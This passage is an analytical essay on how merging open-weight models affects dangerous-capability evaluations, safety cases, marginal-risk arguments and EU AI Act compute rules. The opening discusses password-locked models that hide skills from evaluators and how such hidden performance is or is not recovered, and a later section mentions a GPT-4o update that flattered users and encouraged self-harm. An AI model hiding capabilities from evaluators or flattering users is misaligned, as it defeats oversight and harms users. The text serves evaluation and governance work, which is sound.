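In the contest, training on other tasks did not restore the hidden performance, and neither did training the models to stop refusing. The models already performed normally on those other tasks. This is consistent with the earlier study by Greenblatt and colleagues, in which training on one locked subject often unlocked others, but training on a subject that had never been locked helped little. Evaluators who train a model only on harmless tasks could therefore fail to bring out a suppressed dangerous skill. They may need at least one correct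 example of the dangerous task itself.

Hiding a skill behind a password leaves the whole skill in one model, so it doesn't test whether a merge can combine parts of a skill from two. To test that, evaluators could divide a harmless skill between two parent models, as Chen and colleagues did with facts about spouses and their homes. They would first train a single model on both parts to confirm that it can learn the whole skill, then run their usual merges and screening. If that model learns the skill but none of the 150 merged models has it, the merges may be unable to combine the parts. If a merged model has the skill but the screening rejects it, the evaluators need a better screening test.

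Success on a planted skill would not show that the method finds everything. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that tests on locked models show whether a method can recover skills that a prompt could reach, but not what further training or tools could add. Planted skills may also be unusually easy to recover. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards.

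### Parents that do not exist yet

Before a release, the developer's own fine-tuned versions are the most convenient substitute for future parent models. They share the same base model, and a developer that builds its product from specialist models, as Cohere did with Command A, already has several. But they reflect only the developer's data and aims, not those of later users. The developer could check which subjects people fine-tuned its previous model on, and quickly train a specialist in each. These specialists would probably be weaker than versions that other companies spend a year improving.

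Evaluators can also take versions that outsiders fine-tuned from the previous model, transfer those weight changes to the new one, and use the results as parents for merging. This reflects what people do with such models, but it works only between close versions. Even between neighbouring checkpoints of one model, some of the updates that Lin and colleagues transferred scored more than 20 points below direct fine-tuning. A parent weakened in this way can make merging look less dangerous than it will be. Evaluators can find the worst transfers by testing each parent on its own speciality. A little more fine-tuning may repair these, since Lin and colleagues found that training from a transferred update was faster and more accurate than training from the base model.

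Only tests run after release can use the real parent models. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that a developer probably cannot construct a test that stands in for everything the machine-learning research community might do with a published model. It suggests forecasting improvements and repeating the evaluation as methods advance. Repeat tests miss any versions their makers keep private, and they come too late to stop the release. Evaluators can still use the results to warn defenders and inform the decision about the next model.

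Testing every pair also takes many more merges as parents accumulate. Fifty parents form 1,225 pairs, which would mean 18,375 merges with the same methods and coefficients, or 15 per pair. Testing new parents as they appear is more manageable. The fifty-first would add 50 pairs, or 750 merges, and evaluators could skip parents with no relevant skill.

A developer could estimate how much the early substitutes miss by trying them on an older model. It would run the test with only the parents it had when it released that model, then again with the versions outsiders have published since. If merging gained 2 points with the substitutes and 9 with the real parents, the developer could add about 7 points to its estimate for the next model. This correction would be rough if based on only one older model, because the next model may attract different users who fine-tune it for different purposes.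 METR proposes a similar check, in which evaluators later compare a model's actual performance with their earlier projection.

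## What do later merges do to a safety case?

A developer that publishes a model's weights needs a reason to believe the model will stay safe after other people change it. It can set out that reason in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers start the case when they start developing a system and update it until they retire the system. Nobody can retire every copy of an open-weight model, so a merge can undermine the case years after release.

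### From a broad claim to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This claim is too broad to test directly, so the paper breaks it into narrower claims, each about a particular attacker, method and target. One example is that the model cannot help a technical person without security expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

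Evaluators can check this with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a system to find hidden text. The claim holds if the model does not raise a non-expert's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer also needs evidence that the exercises resemble real attacks and that the evaluators got the best performance out of the model. Goemans and colleagues add *defeaters*, reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on.

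Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument that a developer can use:

| Argument | Why the system is safe | Does it survive publication of the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It is not capable enough to cause the harm | Yes, if it also covers modified versions |
| Control | Restrictions such as monitoring prevent the harm | No, because users can remove the restrictions |
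| Trustworthiness | It could cause the harm but reliably behaves well | Rarely, because a merge can remove refusals |
| Deference | A trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe | Only if the adviser can foresee later modifications |

The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to rely mainly on an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also uses one in its sketch of an early safety case, which would have to show that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

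### The inability argument

Clymer and colleagues give the inability argument a standard form with six premises. The wording below fits it to an open-weight model:

| Premise | Could a later merge show it to be false? |
|---|---|
| 1. The evaluators have identified the ways people could use the model to cause serious harm. | Not usually |
| 2. A model that fails the test tasks cannot help with any of them. | **Yes**, if the merge has an unusual mix of skills |
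| 3. The model scored below the danger threshold, even after fine-tuning for the tasks. | No |
| 4. The fine-tuning brought out the model's full ability. | **Yes**, if the merge brings out ability the model already had |
| 5. The model will stay below the threshold however people modify it. | **Yes** |
| 6. The evaluators are about as good as real attackers at finding ways to misuse the model. | **Yes**, if attackers use merges and the evaluators did not |

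If all six premises are true, nobody can use the model to cause the harm. Premise 3 reports a measurement, so later events can't change it. But premise 5 is a prediction, and any merge that crosses the threshold would prove it false. The developer can't assume that nobody will merge the model, since Ma and colleagues report tens of thousands of merges on public sites.

A merge can also expose a mistake the evaluators made before the release. If merging only brought out an ability the model already had, premise 4 was false from the start, and better fine-tuning could have revealed the ability. If the ability came from another model, the evaluators may have elicited everything the released model could do and still been wrong about premise 5.

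Merging can weaken premise 2 because it can destroy one skill and improve another. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest kinds of attack, because a model that cannot manage those is unlikely to manage anything harder. This makes sense for a model with an ordinary range of skills, but a merged model might fail the easy tasks and still be useful for a difficult, specialised one.

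Premise 6 could fail even if most criminals do not know how to make a good merge. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, points out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A skilled team could publish a merge in the same way, so even a safety case about amateurs has to consider what experts could make for them.

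Goemans and colleagues recommend that evaluators follow leaderboards and technical forums to learn how people are improving similar models. They acknowledge that some people hide their improvements, and that a government may have better training data than the evaluators. For both problems, they propose a conservative threshold that leaves a margin between the measured score and a dangerous one.

### How much room to leave

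Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous to publish if it can complete 50% of a certain kind of cyber task. The version it plans to release completes 38%, and the evaluators' best fine-tuned version completes 44%. An attacker can fine-tune the model too, so the developer has to start from 44%. The inability claim holds if

$$F + m + o + e < T$$

Here $F$ is the fine-tuned score of 44, $T$ is the threshold of 50, and $m$ is the allowance for merging. The developer also needs an allowance $o$ for other later improvements, such as better tools, and a margin $e$ for luck in the test. If $o$ and $e$ were zero, the claim would hold for any $m$ below 6 points.

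The margin for luck depends on the number of tasks, $n$. To keep the risk of underestimating the model to about 5%, the developer can multiply the standard error by 1.645:

$$e = 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.44 \times 0.56}{n}}$$

| Tasks in the test | Margin for luck | Room left for merging and other improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.2 points | none |
| 400 | 4.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |

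With 100 tasks, the test cannot support the claim even if nobody improves the model. With 1,000 tasks, setting aside 2 points for better tools leaves only 1.4 points for gains from merging.

Real tests can be small enough for this to matter. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a 156-question biology test about faulty laboratory procedures. OpenAI used 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, as an indicative threshold. By the same calculation, the developer could be reasonably confident that a model's true ability was below the threshold only if the model scored about 30% or less, and even that leaves no margin for later improvements.

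### Evidence for the allowance

Published research gives no reliable figure for $m$, the amount by which a merge could beat the best fine-tuned version. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning generally did better than merging, which would suggest an allowance of zero, but the Japanese maths merge scored 52.0%, against 43.2% for the best fine-tuned parent. A gain of 8.8 points would take the model in the example over its threshold.

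Hu and colleagues' results on hazardous knowledge are more relevant. Their best blends beat the better parent by 2.4 points for Gemma and 1.7 for Qwen, but Hu and colleagues did not compare the blends with a model fine-tuned for the test. Their results better support a small allowance for extrapolation. When they raised the coefficient from 1.1 to 2, the score on difficult maths problems fell from 55.1% to 0.6%. A developer can repeat that experiment on its own model before release.

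The best evidence would come from merges of the model itself, with a correction for models released later that could be merged with it. Suppose the developer merges its model with its own specialists and beats the fine-tuned version by 1 point. It then checks its previous model and finds that versions outsiders made later allowed merges to gain a further 3 points. With an allowance of 4 points, the total on the test with 1,000 tasks is 44 + 4 + 2.6 = 50.6, which is above the limit of 50, so the claim fails. If the correction were 1 point instead of 3, the total would be 48.6, leaving 1.4 points for better tools.

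A developer with a longer record could instead set the allowance at the largest gain it has seen. If it has $k$ earlier models and the new one is no different in kind, the chance that the new model's gain will be the largest so far is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With four earlier models, the allowance would be too small one time in five. Reducing that to one time in twenty would take 19 earlier models, more than most developers could use for a fair comparison. The average past gain would be an even worse choice, because a safety case has to hold even when a merge is unusually successful.

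Developers have published little about how they choose such allowances. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 25% for its account of how it handles improvements made after training. The developer mentioned a "safety buffer", but the reviewers wanted to know which improvements it had considered and how it had forecast them. OpenAI told METR that it had set its undisclosed thresholds for dangerous biological capability in advance, but did not explain how it chose them.

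Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because more people can modify them and nobody can restrict their use. They leave the size of the difference to an overall judgement that also considers how well society could withstand the harm. Merging is a good reason for a lower threshold, but a developer still has to turn that judgement into a number before comparing it with a test score.

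### What the release adds to other public models

A developer can also argue that its release would make little difference because similar models are already public. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this *marginal risk* as how much a release increases the risk to society beyond that from existing models and other technologies. This argument is separate from inability, because a dangerous model could add almost no risk beyond that from existing models. A model could also be harmless even if it were the most capable open-weight model.

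*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) gives a framework for assessing marginal risk, but states that the framework cannot settle whether to release a model, partly because it does not weigh risks against benefits.

To include merging, the developer has to compare everything people could make with and without the new model. Let $P$ be the set of models already public, and let $C(P)$ be the best score anyone could reach with them by any method, including merges. The addition from a new model $n$ is

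$$\Delta = C(P \cup \{n\}) - C(P)$$

A developer that compares models one at a time instead calculates the new model's score minus the best existing model's score. The two answers can differ in either direction. Suppose the best existing model scores 45 and the best merge of existing models scores 47:

| New model (invented figures) | Its own score | Best merge with an existing model | One-at-a-time comparison | True addition |
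|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which merges well | 42 | 51 | −3 | 4 |
| B, which does not merge | 42 | none | −3 | 0 |
| C, which does not merge | 46 | none | +1 | 0 |

Models A and B look equally harmless when the developer compares them one at a time, but A adds 4 points. Model C looks like a small advance, but people could already do better by merging older models.

A model's compatibility with other models therefore matters as much as its score. On the day of its release, a large model trained from scratch can be merged only with other versions its developer publishes, while a modest fine-tuned version of a popular base model may be compatible with hundreds of models. Reviews of marginal risk tend to concentrate on the most capable new models, and could easily miss a specialized model that adds more through merging than its own score suggests.

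The order of releases also affects which developer appears responsible. If two specialist models add nothing alone but gain 6 points when merged, the first one released counts as adding 0 points and the second as adding 6. The first developer could have missed the risk even with a perfect assessment, because the second model did not exist yet.

Small additions also accumulate, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. If every developer accepts an addition of up to 3 points, five releases could raise the best publicly reachable score by 15 points without anyone breaking the rule. A limit on marginal risk therefore cannot replace a fixed threshold like the 50% in the example.

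### How OpenAI argued for gpt-oss

OpenAI used both arguments when it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Its inability argument was that the model stayed below the company's "High" threshold even after malicious fine-tuning. Its marginal-risk argument was that, on most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already came close to the fine-tuned version's score.

OpenAI first compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned model generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still making the comparison. OpenAI tested them and concluded that they were competitive with its fine-tuned model, so gpt-oss appeared to add less to what existing models could do than it had at the start.

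OpenAI also reported that no open-weight model consistently beat the others in biology. This supports its argument when people can divide a task, because they can already use the best model for each part. The support is weaker when a task needs several skills at once, since no single rival matched gpt-oss on every test. Models with different strengths are also attractive candidates for merging.

gpt-oss could not realistically be merged with the rival models in the comparison, because different companies had trained them separately. So leaving out merges probably made little difference on the day of release. But the comparison could not cover the versions of gpt-oss that other people would fine-tune later. Those versions would share its base, so they could be merged with it and with each other.

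Wallace and colleagues, who ran the study for OpenAI, say that combining gpt-oss with other language models is one method that might have raised its scores. They meant *ensembling*, in which several models run side by side and a program combines their answers. Ensembling does not require a shared base, so it can increase the addition even from a model that does not merge. A complete calculation of $C(P)$ would have to include ensembling.

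### Open weights last, closed models can change

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, then returned to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which had more than three million downloads a month, because it could have stopped offering the files but could not have deleted other people's copies.

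A safety case for a closed model can therefore cover a limited period. Clymer and colleagues call this the *deployment window*, and they recommend a new assessment before the developer extends it. An open-weight model's window has no fixed end. If merging had a 3% chance each year of taking a model over the threshold, the chance over five years would be

$$1 - 0.97^5 \approx 14\%$$

The developer of a closed model could retest it every year and withdraw it if necessary, but the developer of an open-weight model has to accept the whole 14% on the day of release. The risk from an old model's merges may fade once newer public models can do the same things, but nobody knows in advance when that will happen. It also wouldn't be very reassuring if the newer models were dangerous.

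In their cyber template, Goemans and colleagues accept that evaluators may not foresee new kinds of attack, so they ask the developer to monitor for them, revise the safety case when one appears, and be ready to take the model offline. An open-weight developer can do some monitoring and can revise the safety case, but cannot take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues conclude that such a developer needs to foresee more when writing the safety case.

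An outsider who stole a closed model's weights would need compatible models to merge them with. These are scarce because nobody outside the company can fine-tune a secret base model and publish the results. Someone who stole both the base and chat versions could merge them, but in most cases the stolen model itself would be much more dangerous than anything merging added.

The developer may also merge its own models, as Cohere did with Command A. This is easier to manage because the developer can test the merged model before anyone uses it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends new tests whenever the methods used after training change materially, instead of relying on earlier results. The same rule makes sense for a closed model that its developer has merged.

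When an inability argument fails for a closed model, its developer can also fall back on controlling how the model is used. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had met its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is incapable of a serious cyberattack, but it can still restrict and monitor the model's use, which a developer that had published the weights of an equally capable model could not do.

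Some developers could reduce the uncertainty by releasing a model in stages. Casper and colleagues mention letting customers fine-tune a model through an interface before its weights become public. The customers' versions would stay on the developer's computers, so with the customers' permission the developer could merge them and test the results. Those customers would probably resemble the people who later fine-tune the open weights, so merging their versions would be a more realistic test than merging specialists the developer trained itself.

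### Is merging too small to matter?

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that merging deserves little attention. In Hitit and colleagues' study, merges of ordinary fine-tuned models gained about one point on average, while better tools, prompts and scaffolding (supporting software) have often helped much more. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluators will probably not find the best scaffolding for any given task. A newer model can make an even larger difference. GLM-5.3's reported score on ExploitBench was 33 points above the score CAISI measured for GLM-5.2.

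The objection is probably right about the typical merge. A developer with limited time should try good tools and thorough fine-tuning before testing hundreds of merges. If the developer has already left a 20-point margin, a separate allowance for merging may not change the decision.

But other improvements are not always large. When Wallace and colleagues tried to raise gpt-oss's hacking scores with additional training examples and with software that chose among several possible actions, no method added more than 4 points. A developer whose model scored 6 points below the threshold might reasonably allow 4 points for methods like these. If merging added another 2, the model would reach the threshold, and a developer who had left merging out because its effect was smaller would have wrongly concluded that the model stayed below it.

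Tools and merging also affect marginal risk differently. A better tool usually works with many models, so it raises the best score people can reach both with and without the new release. A merge depends on particular weights and may be impossible if they aren't released. Merging could therefore account for most of the marginal risk from a release, even if it improves scores much less than tools do.

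Merges are less of a concern when a newer model is better at everything and anyone can download it, because an attacker could use that model instead. For example, merging Llama 3.0 with Llama 3.1's chat training produced a large gain in maths, but Llama 3.1 itself did even better. This reasoning is weaker when the newest models are closed, or when two public specialist models have skills that no single public model combines. An attacker may then have no better model to switch to, so the developer should include a separate allowance for merging in the safety case.

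## What do current standards and laws require?

The EU's detailed rules on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities don't explicitly require developers to test merges. Developers of the most capable models must thoroughly elicit their models' capabilities and leave a safety margin for later improvements, and both duties could cover merging. For less capable models, a merge could become dangerous even though no one was legally required to test for it.

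The main law, the EU's AI Act, places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the person or company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. If the model has *systemic risk*, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, even if the provider publishes the weights under an open-source licence. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

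### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the part on dangerous capabilities. Providers that don't sign the Code must show in some other way that they comply.

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Its examples include more computing time per answer, better tools and scaffolding, improved prompts, and fine-tuning. Evaluators must also match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. The appendix doesn't mention merging, but its list isn't exhaustive. If those people can merge an open-weight model, evaluators who ignore merging arguably haven't matched their abilities, unless the evaluators' own fine-tuning scores at least as high as merging would.

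This wording fits merging imperfectly, because evaluators could match a criminal group's skill and budget without matching the training in the specialist models that the group downloads for free. Elsewhere, the Code helps fill this gap by requiring signatories to leave a safety margin that accounts for capability improvements after the assessment, possible weaknesses in elicitation, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. A developer could therefore use the record of merges made from its earlier models to set the margin for a new model.

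Before a release, the signatory also sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For example, a developer could write that its explanation would no longer hold if somebody published a compatible cyber specialist model that solved more than 45% of the developer's test tasks. If that happened, the developer would have to update the report.

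The developer has to monitor the model after release to notice such a change. The Code suggests checking public leaderboards, software repositories and forums, where merges often appear first. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model. For an open-weight model, this would only stop new downloads from the developer.

The Code also allows lighter testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the developer has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must have no known features that would foreseeably increase the risk. A model with modest scores could easily meet the benchmark condition even if it merges well with powerful public specialist models. A developer that knew about those models should treat this compatibility as a relevant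 difference, but the Code doesn't list it among the things to check.

### Who is responsible for a merge?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) mention merging in two places. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

If a developer merges versions of its own model, the result usually counts as a later stage of the same model. The developer must assess systemic risk throughout the model's life, so it can't treat the merge as a separate product that needs no assessment.

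Different rules apply when an outsider changes the model. The outsider becomes the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the change took more than a third of the computation used to train the original:

$$C_{\text{change}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

The Commission explains that people usually change a model by training it on more data, and that training on a given amount of data takes more computation for a larger model. A limit relative to the original training therefore treats large and small models alike. This reasoning doesn't work for merging, which uses no data at all. At five operations per weight for a merge and six per weight per token for training, a merge of two parents takes this fraction of the computation used to train a model on $D$ tokens:

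$$\frac{5}{6D}$$

For a model trained on 7 trillion tokens, this is about $10^{-13}$, whatever the model's size. If only the arithmetic counts, no merge could come close to one third.

The second mention of merging suggests that the computation counted might include more than the merge arithmetic, because a developer that merges weights must add the computation used to train them to the model's cumulative training compute. But the guidelines use the cumulative figure to decide whether a model has systemic risk, and for models that do. For other models, they count only computation that directly contributes to changes in the weights. They don't specify which figure to use for an outsider's merge under the one-third test.

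### An example with numbers

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on about 7 trillion tokens, which takes $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A company then fine-tunes it on chemistry, using another $10^{21}$ operations. The threshold for becoming a provider is a third of the original training compute, or $10^{24}$ operations. The company used a thousandth of that, so it does not become a provider.

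A hobbyist then merges the chemistry model with the original. Whether the hobbyist has passed the limit depends on what counts:

| Computation counted towards the hobbyist's change | Operations | Above the limit of 10²⁴? |
|---|---|---|
| The merge itself | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | No |
| The merge and the chemistry fine-tuning | 10²¹ | No |
| The merge and all the training behind the chemistry model | 3.001 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

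Counting all the training would put almost every merge above the limit, because each parent contains the full training of the shared base. The European Commission probably doesn't intend this, since it writes in its published answers to common questions that people who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

The shared base causes a similar problem when somebody adds up the cumulative total to see whether a merge has passed $10^{25}$ operations. Suppose there are several specialists, each fine-tuned from the same base with $10^{21}$ operations:

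| Merge | Total if the base counts once | Total if the base counts for every parent |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 3.002 × 10²⁴ | 6.002 × 10²⁴ |
| Four specialists | 3.004 × 10²⁴ | 1.2004 × 10²⁵ |

If the base model's training computation is counted again for each specialist, a merge of four small specialists would be presumed to have systemic risk. The guidelines don't settle whether to count it that way, but counting it once makes more sense. Their general rule is to count the computation that contributed to a model's capabilities, and the developer trained the base only once.

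The problem is harder when the specialists take more compute to train. Suppose three companies each use $4 \times 10^{23}$ operations to fine-tune the same base model, which is below the limit of $10^{24}$. Somebody then adds all three task vectors to the base. If the fine-tuning counts, the merged model has had $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations of additional training, which exceeds the limit.

But the same person could describe the merge as a change to one of the specialists. That specialist took $3.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, so the limit rises to about $1.13 \times 10^{24}$. The other two specialists add only $8 \times 10^{23}$, which puts the merge below the limit even though its weights are the same. The guidelines don't specify which parent counts as the original.

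If a company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the guidelines use a fixed limit instead. For a model without systemic risk, this limit is about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, one-thirtieth of the limit in the example. All three companies would then be above it.

It is also unclear whether the compute used to search for a good merge counts as training compute. Tests that only measure a model don't count, but an automated search uses its test scores to improve the merge, so its tests arguably should. Counting them would add little, because testing 1,000 merges of this model on 500 questions each would take about $7 \times 10^{19}$ operations, only 7% as much as the chemistry fine-tuning.

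Even a merge above the limit may have no provider under the Act, which applies to models that people supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for them. A hobbyist who uploads a merge for fun may not meet that condition, and a criminal who keeps a merge private doesn't put it on the market.

### Who has to foresee the danger?

The Commission justifies the one-third limit partly on the grounds that the original developer of a model with systemic risk can't reasonably foresee how a change above the limit will affect that risk. Whoever makes such a change therefore takes on the duty to assess the risk.

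This suggests that the original developer is responsible for foreseeing smaller changes. The guidelines don't state this, and it doesn't strictly follow, since a small change could also be unpredictable. But it fits the other rules, because nobody else has to assess the effect of a small change, and the Code requires the developer to allow for capability improvements after its assessment. A developer that publishes the weights knows that people will merge them, even if it can't predict how.

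Developers can't reasonably be expected to foresee every merge. A sensible reading is that they should test merges with existing compatible models, estimate what later specialists might add, and keep watching for them. The three expensive specialists are a harder case, because their combined training exceeds the amount at which the Commission thinks the original developer can no longer foresee the effect. If the person who merges them is not a provider either, nobody might be responsible for the most unpredictable merges.

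The rules leave a larger gap for models below the level for systemic risk. The base model in the example took $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, less than a third of the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Unless its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact, its developer has no duty under these rules to test whether the model or its merges can help with weapons or cyberattacks.

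The Commission could designate an unusually capable merge, but only after learning that it exists. In a statement published with the Code, the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter worried that the $10^{25}$ threshold would soon cover hundreds of models instead of only the most advanced ones. They suggested that the Commission consider thresholds based on capability. Such thresholds would also suit merging better, because merging can add a skill with almost no new computation.

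### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, order recalls and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so some older open-weight models that people still merge are not yet fully covered.

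The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

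*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. These questions concern closed models that their developers were running, so the answers are unlikely to clarify who is responsible for a merge of open weights.

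The AI Office may have discussed merging with companies in private. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify. As of May 2026, the European Commission's page for the guidelines had only the July 2025 version.

Uuk also describes an open letter in which several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and a group of researchers call for full enforcement. They point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results. The one-third test also relies on companies' own declarations, since an outsider usually can't verify how much computation went into a fine-tuned model. Checking a merged model would require computation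 figures for every parent model.

### Practice in the UK, the US and companies

Britain's AISI tests models but has no regulation to enforce. Its elicitation protocol lists only methods that leave the weights unchanged, so tests using those methods don't measure the most an attacker could achieve by changing the weights.

In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-1, which advises developers to measure and manage misuse risk before they deploy a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes fine-tuning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but they can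 choose their own elicitation methods.

| Rule or guidance | Legal force | Fine-tuning | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.2 | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Named as a way to elicit capabilities | Not named |
| EU guidelines | Not binding, but guide enforcement | Treated as a change to the model | Named for a model's lifecycle and training compute, but not for testing |
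| AISI's elicitation protocol | None | Not among the listed methods | Not among the listed methods |
| California's Act | Binding | Counts towards training compute | Not named |
| Framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai | Voluntary | Part of a worst-case analysis | Part of a worst-case analysis |

Companies that publish weights have sometimes done more than the law requires. OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss and Thinking Machines' study of Inkling are examples, although neither covered specialist models that other companies might publish later. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai mentions merging, but its recommendation doesn't show that a developer has followed it for a particular model.

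### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues proposed reporting with and without safeguards, and the Code of Practice now includes something close to this. A signatory's report must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when evaluators have fully elicited its abilities. It must also explain how the evaluators elicited those abilities and how scores differ between versions.

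This information goes to the AI Office, and the public may see much less of it. Signatories have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive details. Researchers who later find a capable merged model may therefore be unable to tell whether its capabilities exceed what the developer measured.

For an open-weight model, it would help to report two more scores. Suppose the released version completes 40 of 100 tasks, a version without refusals completes 52, the best fine-tuned version completes 54 and the best merge completes 55. Most of the difference comes from refusals, and the best merge completes only one more task than the best fine-tuned version. If somebody later publishes a merge that completes 63, the developer has a clear reason to revise its assessment. If the developer had reported only the score of 40, nobody could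 tell how much of the increase to 63 was new.

One objection is that these figures would show attackers which models are worth merging. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing the scores but giving the names of the parent models and the merging coefficients only to regulators and trusted evaluators. A very large gain from merging would be dangerous to disclose even without those details, but it would also be a strong reason not to publish the weights.

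### Should a standard name merging?

"State of the art" is open to interpretation, so a developer that fine-tunes its model carefully could reasonably believe it has done enough without testing merges. If Appendix 3.2 listed merging next to fine-tuning, the developer would have to either test merges or explain why they couldn't matter.

There are also reasonable arguments against it. A list of techniques can go out of date, and the chairs of the Code's safety chapter suggested updates only about every two years, except in emergencies. The duty to match likely attackers already covers merging if attackers use it. Fine-tuning has worked better than merging in most comparisons, so a strict requirement could take time and expert markers away from more useful tests.

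A more serious concern is that a developer could merge its model with two unsuitable models, find no gain and report that it had met the requirement. This could be worse than not testing, because readers might take the result as evidence that merging is safe. Requiring a fixed number of merges wouldn't solve the problem, because the choice of models matters more than the number of attempts.

On balance, a standard should explicitly cover merging, but only for models whose weights the developer plans to publish and for merges the developer releases itself. It should require the developer to justify its choice of parent models, compare the best merge with a fine-tuned model, and repeat the test when an important compatible model appears. A developer could skip the test if its model were far below the danger threshold, or if the developer showed that no compatible parent was likely to add a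 relevant skill. For most closed models, outsiders don't have the weights to merge them, so the requirement would add work with little benefit.

The Commission could separately fix the compute rules by stating that the compute for a shared base model counts only once, explaining whether fine-tuning by earlier companies counts towards an outsider's merge, and defining which parent model is the original. These changes would make responsibility clearer, but a merge of specialist models that took little compute to train would still fall far below any compute limit. The Commission would need to judge such merges by what the resulting model can do.
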